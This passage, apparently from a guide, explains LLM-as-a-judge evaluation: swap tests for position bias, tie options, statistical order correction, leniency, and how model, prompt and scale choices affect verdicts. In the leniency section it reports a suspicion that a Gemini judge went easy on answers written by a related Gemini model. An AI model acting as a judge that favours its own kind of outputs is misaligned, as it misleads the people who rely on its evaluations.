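The swap test shows a judge the same two candidates in both orders and compares the verdicts. It needs no human labels, because if the judge picks a different candidate after the swap, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

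Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has an old and a new chatbot, and a judge compares their replies to 100 customer questions. It can answer A, B or "equal", and it sees every pair in both orders. The counts below are invented:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner twice | 52 |
| First slot twice (a different winner each time) | 18 |
| Second slot twice (a different winner each time) | 6 |
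| "Equal" once, a winner once | 14 |
| "Equal" twice | 10 |

Several rates follow from these counts:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | (18 + 6) / 100 | 24% |
| Total order disagreement | (18 + 6 + 14) / 100 | 38% |
| Winner coverage | 52 / 100 | 52% |
| Order consistency | (52 + 10) / 100 | 62% |
| Reversals among pairs with a winner in both orders | 24 / (52 + 24) | 32% |

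A study could reasonably report this judge's inconsistency as 24%, 32% or 38%, depending on how it treats ties. The names for the measures also vary. Gu and colleagues list "position consistency" for how often a judge keeps its choice after a swap, "conflict rate" for how often it doesn't, and "preference fairness" for how far it favours one slot. This judge favours the first slot, with 18 reversals towards it and 6 towards the second. Random variation would, on average, produce equal numbers of each.

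Suppose the new chatbot won 32 of the 52 stable pairs and the old one won 20. Leaving aside the 14 pairs with a single "equal", a shop that always put the new chatbot first would count 32 + 18 = 50 wins for it and 20 + 6 = 26 for the old one, a ratio of almost two to one. If the shop changed only the order and always put the new chatbot second, it would count 38 wins for each.

### Summaries of equal length

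In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran swap tests on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four open-weight models each summarized every article, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries of the same article. Four judges each compared every pair in both orders, first with the article placed before the summaries and then with it after them.

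Zarei and colleagues first had to control the length of the summaries. In the original drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. A judge that always chose the longer summary would pass every swap test, so a preference for length can hide position bias. They set a target of one tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words, and the model rewrote its summary until it was within 10% of the target. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

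Bias may not explain all of the original 74%. One summarizer's first drafts were typically less than a quarter of the target length, so some longer summaries probably won because they covered more of the article. The preference for longer outputs was also weaker in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where LLM judges ranked five responses at a time and the longer response came out ahead in only 53.7% of the implied pairs. Zarei and colleagues report no reversal rates for the original drafts, so it is unclear how much position bias the differences in length had masked.

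With length controlled and no option to call a tie, 24% to 53% of the verdicts reversed after a swap. The figures are percentages of the 1,200 pairs:

| Judge | Layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3 | 1.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Article first | 10.7 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
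| GPT-4o mini | Summaries first | 10.2 | 35.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8.4 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Article first | 19.3 | 5.9 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summaries first | 11.3 | 12.3 | 23.7 |

Some of these reversals would have happened without a swap. For a judge with no position bias, the second order is just another repeat, so its reversal rate should equal the rate at which its verdicts change between identical runs. Zarei and colleagues measured that rate by running the summaries-first prompt three times on 50 of the articles. They did not subtract it from the reversal rate, but the subtraction is informative:

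| Judge (summaries first) | Reversal rate | Changed between identical runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9 | 1.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6 | 12.8 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.7 | 14.9 | 8.8 |

More than half of GPT-OSS-120B's reversals in this layout are therefore probably noise, which would also explain why they split almost evenly between the two slots. GPT-4o mini gives nearly the same verdicts every time, and almost all of its reversals come from changing the order.

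### Which slot does a judge favour?

The article is next to the first summary when it comes before both summaries, and next to the second when it comes after them. In seven of the eight rows of the forced-choice results, the judge reversed more often towards the summary next to the article. This is clearest for DeepSeek-V3.1, which would appear to favour the first summary in a study that used only the article-first layout and the second in a study that used only the article-last layout.

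The pattern is weaker than "seven of eight" suggests. For GPT-OSS-120B with the summaries first, the two slots differ by only one point. The pattern also depends on other parts of the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the prompt with the summaries first, GPT-4o mini chose the first slot in 59.5% of its verdicts, up from 37.2%. The judge now favoured the summary further from the article, although the article's position had not changed and the judge chose "equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts.

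Another study of summaries contradicts the pattern outright. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave three judges 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, always with the source text first. All three leaned towards the second summary:

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
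| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

The result for GPT-4o mini at least agrees with Zarei and colleagues, since that model was the only judge in their study to favour the second slot when the article came first. The other two judges were not in that study. The prompts also differed, and the SummEval summaries came from older systems and were not controlled for length.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates each judge's preference for a position from its preference for a summary. They estimate that Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 110 times as often as the first. The estimated ratio is about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o mini and about 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the margin of error for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes no preference for either position.

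Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that most LLM judges favoured the first position. More recently, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project tested eight models and found that they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time (*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*). In the largest of these comparisons, *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 15 judges and 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 evaluations. They found that position bias is not due to chance but varies considerably between judges and tasks. A developer therefore can't look up the direction of a judge's bias and has to measure it with the prompt the judge will use.

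### Are reversals a sign of a close call?

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. If so, the reversed pairs should be more alike than the stable ones. To test this, they converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the two embeddings in each pair were. Similarity averaged 0.876 for reversed pairs and 0.868 for stable pairs, out of a maximum of 1, which is a negligible difference. The difference in how similar the summaries were in grammatical and logical structure was just as negligible (0.375 against 0.371).

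They explain the missing gap by saying all the pairs are close, because every pair summarizes the same article at the same length. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a large gap would also have supported it. The measure can detect some differences, because when judges could call a tie, the pairs they called equal in both orders averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs with a winner in both orders.

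A bigger problem is that similar content doesn't mean similar quality. Two summaries can be nearly identical except for one wrong number, which should decide the comparison, while summaries that select different facts can be equally good. The similarity test is therefore weak evidence of whether two outputs are close in quality.

Studies that vary the quality gap give better support. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and ran swap tests on every pair. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six. The table shows total order disagreement, in percent, for seven of the 13 judges:

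| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 46.4 |

Disagreement roughly tripled for most judges. Feng and colleagues write that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their figures match that claim only for Gemini. Shi and colleagues also found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt.

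Some of the increase in Feng and colleagues' study may be random variation, which also grows when a decision is close. The judges ran at their default temperatures, and the study doesn't report how often individual verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated in the same order. Human annotators also disagreed more on the hard pairs (33.2%) than on the easy ones (14.5%). But different people judged the two orders, so these figures measure disagreement between people and can't show whether order affects a person's verdict.

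Another result from Zarei and colleagues fits their theory. When the judges had to choose a winner separately for consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, again without ties, the reversal rate rose in seven of eight settings and reached 82% for GPT-4o mini with the summaries first. Modern models rarely write clumsy sentences, so a judge that must pick the more fluent of two summaries may have little besides position to base its choice on.

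A judge could also add the same small bonus to the first answer in every comparison. This would change the winner only when the second answer is better by less than the bonus, so the reversals would again be concentrated among close calls. If the judge uses position only as a fallback, letting it call a tie should remove most of the bias. That option may not help if the judge adds a constant bonus, because the bonus can still make one answer the clear winner.

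### Letting the judge call a tie

Adding an "equal" option requires no extra calls, but in the main experiment it did not reliably make verdicts more consistent between orders. Reversals became rarer in seven of eight settings, but total order disagreement rose in six because judges often returned "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversal rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but it returned "equal" in only one order on another 26.4% of pairs, so its total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

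DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved as if it had a constant preference for one slot. It called a tie on only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article first, and on none with the summaries first. Its disagreement in the article-first layout still rose from 53% to 70%, so the changed instruction did affect its verdicts.

How often a judge returns a tie also depends on its settings. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120B returned "equal" in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. The share of ties from one configuration is therefore a poor estimate of how many pairs are really equal.

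Without the option to declare a tie, however, ties can't be recovered from the verdicts. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove this for forced choices in general. If a judge picks A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, it might have had a preference every time. The data would be the same if it had found half the pairs indistinguishable and picked A in 60% of each half.

### Judging each criterion after a reflection

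Zarei and colleagues got better results by combining the "equal" option with a longer procedure. The judge first writes a short analysis of each summary by itself, covering the four criteria without naming a winner. It then reads both summaries and both analyses and compares the summaries on each criterion separately. The table compares total order disagreement, in percent, under three procedures. The last column shows how often the full procedure produced the same winner in both orders.

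| Judge | Layout | One overall choice | By criterion, no ties or reflection | By criterion, with both | Same winner twice, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 53.3 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Article first | 28.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Summaries first | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
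| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27.1 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Article first | 25.2 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Summaries first | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |

The paper emphasizes a 44% to 65% reduction in disagreement, but this is relative to forced choices by criterion, which usually did worse than the simple prompt asking for one overall choice. Someone who now uses the simple prompt would see a smaller benefit in most settings. Compared with that prompt, the full procedure reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it for GPT-4o mini with the article first.

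Most of the agreement between the two orders comes from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the criterion-level comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no order disagreement but would be useless for choosing between outputs. The typical disagreement was 4% on fluency, where the judges mostly answered "equal", and 43% on informativeness, where they had to pick the summary that kept the more important facts. On informativeness, total disagreement was higher than for the single overall choice in six of eight settings, although outright reversals were rarer in all eight.

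The procedure also makes agreement easier, because the judge reads the same two analyses in both orders. A mistake in an analysis, such as a false claim that a summary omits the main finding, can produce the same wrong winner twice. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't say whether the more consistent verdicts are also more accurate. The analyses also add about a third more calls to a full swap test of four summaries per article and make every comparison prompt longer.

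Feng and colleagues tried a lighter version. The judge writes one rubric per question and uses it for every pair of answers, to keep its standard the same. This reduced order disagreement on hard pairs by 16%. Panels of three different judges need three times as many calls, and their order disagreement was 2% to 13% lower than their best member's. Debates between several copies of one model increased disagreement in three of four tests. With Qwen3-4B on hard pairs, for example, it rose from 39% to 65%.

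### Telling the judge to ignore the order

The cheapest remedy for position bias is a sentence in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends telling the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation. However, this instruction can overcorrect. When Padolsey told models to avoid position bias, with the options labelled (A) and (B), their preference for the second option grew by more than five percentage points. In one setup that had been fairly balanced, the instruction led them to choose A only 26.6% of the time.

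The effect changed with the labels, so the same sentence might help in another prompt. Padolsey also tried labels without a natural order, such as "ID_123". These reduced the preference for the second option by four to seven points, but often left a noticeable bias. Both changes are easy to try, but a swap test is needed to check whether they worked.

### Running both orders, or a random one

The handbook also recommends running every comparison in both orders, accepting a winner only if the verdicts agree, and otherwise recording a tie. This doubles the number of calls. In the shop's example, the new chatbot would have 32 wins, the old one 20, and the other 48 pairs would be ties. The judge called only ten of those pairs equal in both orders, and its verdicts on the other 38 disagreed, so the two kinds of tie are worth recording separately.

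Verdicts that stay the same after the swap rarely contradict each other. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which all three comparisons had a stable winner, and checked for circles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. At most 1.7% of these sets contained one. But in the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of 800 sets had three stable winners. For a judge as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on SummEval, the rule would turn 908 of 1,000 pairs into ties, and the money would be better spent on a different judge.

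Coherent verdicts can still be wrong. When Zarei and colleagues combined both orders into one verdict per pair, with the "equal" option available, the kappa between their judges was only 0.29 to 0.52. When two judges give different verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong, even if both are stable.

Random order needs only one call per pair. Individual verdicts remain as biased as before, but neither chatbot benefits from its position on average. In the shop's example, the new chatbot would have the advantage of the first slot in half the pairs, so the expected count is halfway between 50 to 26 and 38 to 38, which is 44 to 32. The new chatbot still leads by 12 wins, as it does among the stable pairs, but its share of wins falls from 62% to 58%. Position bias therefore makes the chatbots look more alike, so the shop needs more pairs to establish which is better.

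With more than two candidates, random order may be the only practical choice, since five answers can appear in 120 orders. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* shuffled the responses for every call. Across 15,000 rankings, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. A bias this small does little harm when the order is random.

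### Correcting for order statistically

Instead of discarding the pairs that reverse, a statistical model can estimate the effect of position and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that each judge has a score for every candidate model and a constant preference *b* for the first slot. If *p* is the probability that the judge prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j*, then

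$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j \pm b$$

with a plus sign when *i* comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. Suppose a judge prefers the new chatbot 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The left side of the equation is 2.20 in one order and −0.41 in the other. Half their sum is 0.90, the difference between the chatbots, and half the gap between them is 1.30, the value of *b*. Without position bias, the judge would prefer the new chatbot about 71% of the time.

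With carefully chosen orders, the method can separate position from quality using one call per pair. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the candidate named first in each pair has the first slot. Adding the three equations cancels the scores and leaves 3*b*. The estimate still needs many comparisons to be precise.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of questions with human preferences. They removed most of the verdicts from one of the two orders, leaving only 5% of the comparisons swapped. Rankings that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while rankings that modelled it stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

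The weak point is the assumption that *b* is constant. In the main experiment, moving the article or even adding a tie option changed the direction of a judge's bias, so *b* would have to be re-estimated after every change to the prompt. The correction also applies to the ranking of models and can't show whether a judge was right about a particular pair.

Cai and colleagues treat agreement with people as a separate problem, because a judge without position bias can still prefer different answers than people do. *DIAL* therefore uses a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the corrected scores. It also adjusts the weight given to the judges, relying more on the human data when the judges predict human preferences poorly.

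The result still depends on who supplies the labels. Zhang, Meng and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini's order-corrected verdicts on SummEval with the labels of three experts and five crowdworkers, and predicted each person's labels from everyone else's. Including the judge raised prediction accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for the experts, but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for the crowdworkers.

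## How the design choices compare in size with the choice of model

Most of the studies so far changed one part of the judge prompt at a time, each with its own judges, texts and measures, so their figures can't show whether a new scale matters more than a longer prompt or a different model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied these choices together. They used ten reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer), including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

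Each model was run with three prompts. The minimal prompt gives only the task and the permitted answers. The short one adds instructions and three or four examples. The long one adds detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

### Crossing the choices

In the rating tasks, each of the 10 models rated every sentence with every combination of three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which makes 120 designs. To isolate the effect of the scale, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compare, in pairs, the four designs that share a model and a prompt, then average the differences over all 30 such groups. Only the scale changes within a group, so any difference comes from the scale or from random variation.

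Crossing also guards against mistaking a stable judge for a dependable one. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores from four prompts, three models and five runs of each combination. The variance has these parts:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between texts | 1.089 |
| Texts that one prompt rates differently from another | 0.052 |
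| Texts that one model rates differently from another | 0.154 |
| Texts that particular pairings of prompt and model rate differently | 0.072 |
| Random variation between runs, and anything left over | 0.108 |

Repeating one prompt with one model measures only the error in the last row, so reliability appears to be 1.367 / 1.475 = 0.93. If the scores should stay about the same with another reasonable prompt and model, the three middle rows also count as error, and reliability is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. The numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any judge.

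### Ratings of sentiment and toxicity

The judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the judges' scores to that scale and compared each design's average score with the human average. On average, a design's score differed from the human score by 0.11 points.

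That figure makes the judges look more precise than they are, because ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low. The average error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The two measures differ widely for TextBlob, an old program that looks up words in a list. Its average sentiment score was only 0.02 points off, but it missed by 1.46 points on a typical sentence.

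The table shows how far a design's average score moved when one choice changed, with the largest single shift in brackets:

| Choice | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |
| Scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |

The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems with toxicity ratings. Zero works as a midpoint for sentiment, which runs from negative to positive. For toxicity, a harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge may read 0 as "no toxicity". A 0 converts to 4 on the human scale, so the rating is three points too high. If a judge did this with a tenth of the sentences, its average would rise by 0.3, close to the observed average excess of 0.31 on this scale. Longer prompts, which spell out what the scores mean, reduced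 the problem.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's claim that the model is the dominant source of variation in both tasks holds for average toxicity ratings only if the centred scale is excluded. It does not hold for the error on individual sentences. Prompt detail changed that error by 0.12 points for toxicity, while the model changed it by 0.07. For sentiment, the scale had the largest effect on the error.

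They also report that changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of cases, compared with 38% to 53% for the other choices. The 83% can't be a share of model pairs, because at most 25 of the 45 pairs among ten models can lean in opposite directions. It matches 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, which suggests that it counts combinations where at least two models were biased in opposite directions. There are more chances to find opposite biases among ten models than among three prompts, so the comparison favours the conclusion that the model matters most.

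No model was best in every design. Five models each ranked first in at least one of the 12 sentiment designs, and GLM-5.3 ranked first in four toxicity designs but ninth in two others. Many of these judges are so close in quality that small changes can reorder them.

### Leniency

The classification task uses 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to them. The judge sees the question, the answer and the verified solution, and decides whether the answer is correct. Reasoning effort (low or medium) replaces the scale as a design choice, so there are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 designs. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

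Accuracy treats all errors alike. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accept an answer. Suppose that two judges mark the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 59 | 51 |
| Right answers rejected | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 31 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Leniency | 90% | 10% |
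| Answers passed | 68% | 52% |

A developer using judge A would think that the model answers 68% of questions correctly, and one using judge B would think 52%.

The real judges differed in the same way. These counts, out of 3,600 verdicts per judge, follow from the error totals and leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report:

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Leniency |
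|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 are equally accurate, but Claude accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers as DeepSeek. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejects a correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect something like self-preference, since a related Gemini model wrote the answers. Having the same judges mark answers from another company's model would test this.

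Leniency also depends on how many of the answers are right. A judge that mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers has a leniency of 40% on the constructed set above, but 80% if only 20 of the 100 answers are right. Leniency figures are therefore comparable only between judges that marked the same items.

### Why long prompts made judges stricter

Leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The counts are out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt:

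| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The 29-point drop comes from 81 fewer wrong acceptances and 150 more wrong rejections, which together are only about 2% of the verdicts.

The long prompt also changes the criterion by telling the judge to check that the reasoning is sound and to reject an answer with a critical error even if the final result looks plausible. A judge that follows these instructions will reject a correct result with a flawed derivation, which the minimal prompt gives it no particular reason to do. The experiment has no long prompt without these instructions, so it can't show whether detail alone makes judges stricter.

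Vaugrante and Hagendorff's labels add to the problem, because a verdict counted as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 designs gave it. All the designs agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124. People decided only the remaining 47. A judge that rejects an answer for bad reasoning therefore counts as wrong if nearly all the other designs accept it. Of the 150 additional wrong rejections under the long prompt, 125 were on the 124 answers with near agreement.

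On the 47 answers that people labelled, the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%. This sample is too small to establish an improvement, but the result doesn't support the idea that long prompts make judges worse.

The labels also guarantee a high average accuracy. No design can be wrong on the 429 unanimous answers, and at most a tenth of the verdicts on the next 124 can be wrong, so the average would be above 90% even if every verdict on the other 47 answers were wrong. The judges were also given the solution, which made their job easier, as it did for the judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

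Low reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy (96.4% against 96.5%) or leniency (66.9% against 69.2%), perhaps because comparing an answer with a solution takes little thought. It changed 2.0% of individual verdicts, while changing the prompt changed 2.5% and changing the model changed 4.1%. The study has no baseline from repeated identical runs, but if reasoning effort makes no real difference, random variation alone changes roughly 2.0% of verdicts. The prompt then adds only about half a percentage point and the model about two. These differences are better evidence for the importance of the model than the leniency figures are.

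### Other measurements of model and prompt

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also attributes more of the variance to the choice of model than to the wording of the prompt. Three judges marked 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the prompt. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how the judges reacted to the wording accounted for 12.4%. A wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has little effect on average, but it matters to a developer who uses only one of them.

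These shares describe an average over many items, which makes the judge look more important than it is for any single score. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, and the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.95 between judges. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the question variance to 1.53 / 80 = 0.02. The judge variance stays at 0.95 if one judge scores everything, because a judge that is too generous on one question tends to be too generous on the next.

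Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks and checked whether statistical tests on those labels led to the right conclusions. Characteristics of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in errors, the model's labelling performance for 8%, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. Although the prompt had little effect on average, a researcher who deliberately chose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could obtain a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

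### Does subjectivity make design matter more?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that design choices matter more for more subjective tasks. They point out that changing the model altered 36.5% of verdicts on the 47 ambiguous answers, compared with 4.1% overall. This comparison is circular because they define an answer as ambiguous when the designs disagree about it.

The rating tasks are a fairer test. People agreed less about toxicity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), and the judges' toxicity ratings also varied more. When the centred scale is excluded, changing the scale affected both tasks almost equally, but the choice of model still had about twice as much effect on toxicity ratings as on sentiment ratings, and prompt detail had more than twice as much.

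However, these are only two tasks, and they differ in more than subjectivity. Across 37 tasks, Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. How often that happens also depends on how close a result is to the threshold for statistical significance, so their finding doesn't refute the claim about ratings. But it makes human disagreement a doubtful predictor of which judges will be sensitive to their design.

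### Minimal or detailed prompts?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff advise developers to prefer minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort. The advice on prompts is reasonable for sentiment, where agreement with people was practically the same with all three prompts. For toxicity, however, the long prompt did better in their own results, reducing the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50 points and raising alpha against the human ratings from 0.910 to 0.941.

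They attribute much of this gain to the centred scale, which the long prompt made less harmful. That explains most of the improvement in average scores, but probably not most of the improvement on individual sentences, because prompt detail still changed the error by 0.10 points without that scale, compared with 0.12 with it. Huynh and colleagues also improved GPT-4o's essay scoring by adding context and examples, which is further evidence against a general preference for short prompts. A minimal prompt is a sensible default when the judge has the correct answer or everybody understands the criterion in the same way. Otherwise the longer prompt is worth testing, provided it doesn't add requirements people never applied.

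### Separating consistency from agreement with people

A detailed prompt could make a judge more consistent without making it better at telling good texts from bad ones. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to measure consistency and this ability separately. Item response theory is a set of statistical models that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. The paper treats each text as a student and each version of the judge prompt as a question.

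Choi and colleagues made three small edits to each prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. The probability that text *j* gets a score of at least *k* with prompt version *p* is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the quality of the text, *β<sub>pk</sub>* is the quality at which a score of *k* or more becomes as likely as not, and *α<sub>p</sub>* is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Quality stays the same across the four versions, while *α* and *β* can change. For example, let *α* be 2 and the text's quality 1. If the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a few synonyms raise the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the text is the same.

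The first phase uses no human labels. It measures inconsistency as how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score varies between prompt versions, and 0.10 or less counts as consistent. It also measures marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates, and 0.70 or more counts as acceptable. A judge can pass one test and fail the other. When GPT-4o rated the coherence of news summaries, its reliability was 0.94 but its inconsistency was 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating whether summaries were consistent with their articles, had an inconsistency of 0.07 but a reliability of 0.55. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion.

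Detailed prompts mainly improved consistency. They lowered Gemini's inconsistency on each of five criteria for conversations, in one case from 0.17 to 0.04, while its reliability changed by at most 0.03.

Marginal reliability is easy to misread because the model estimates quality, *θ*, from the judge's own scores. A judge that always rewarded length would score well on it, but *θ* would then measure length. The second phase is meant to catch this by fitting the same model to human ratings and comparing the two distributions of estimated quality. But it doesn't compare the estimates text by text, so a judge that ranked every text in the opposite order from people could produce the same distribution and appear perfectly aligned.

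A plot of estimated quality against human scores is more informative. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rose with the human scores. For the visual quality of edited images, some estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests the judges were responding to something other than what people meant by quality.

### Combining several models

If models lean in different directions, averaging their scores should cancel part of the bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores of every possible group of three designs with different models. This reduced the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity, or by 28% and 19% when the three models shared a prompt and scale. The gains were only about 0.03 and 0.06 points on the seven-point scale because the bias was small to begin with. Averaging two models gave the largest part of the benefit, and using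 more than three added little.

Messing checked the effect against human votes on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena. Averaging three judges with five prompts each raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each reply separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the replies directly. This takes 15 verdicts instead of one, and Messing doesn't compare it with 15 verdicts from a single judge. Averaging also breaks ties between whole-number scores, which may be why separate scoring gained more.

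Using several judge models need not require more judge calls than using one. Zhu and colleagues had five systems answer each MT-Bench question several times and compared ways of using five judge calls per question. When one judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked system differed from the five-judge panel's choice in 51% of resamples. Having all five judges score a single answer reduced this to 27%, and giving each of five answers to a different judge reduced it to 20%. The panel's average scores for the top two systems were only about 0.03 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the high rate for single judges is less alarming than it sounds.

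The panel is also the standard of comparison, so if all five judges prefer longer answers, rotating them will reproduce that preference. Kishore built such a preference into simulated scores, then averaged the scores across four prompts and three models. The averages correlated with the simulated human ratings at 0.88 and passed the usual tests of agreement, but they still included extra credit for length that the simulated human ratings did not.

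## Tools in which users write and test their own criteria

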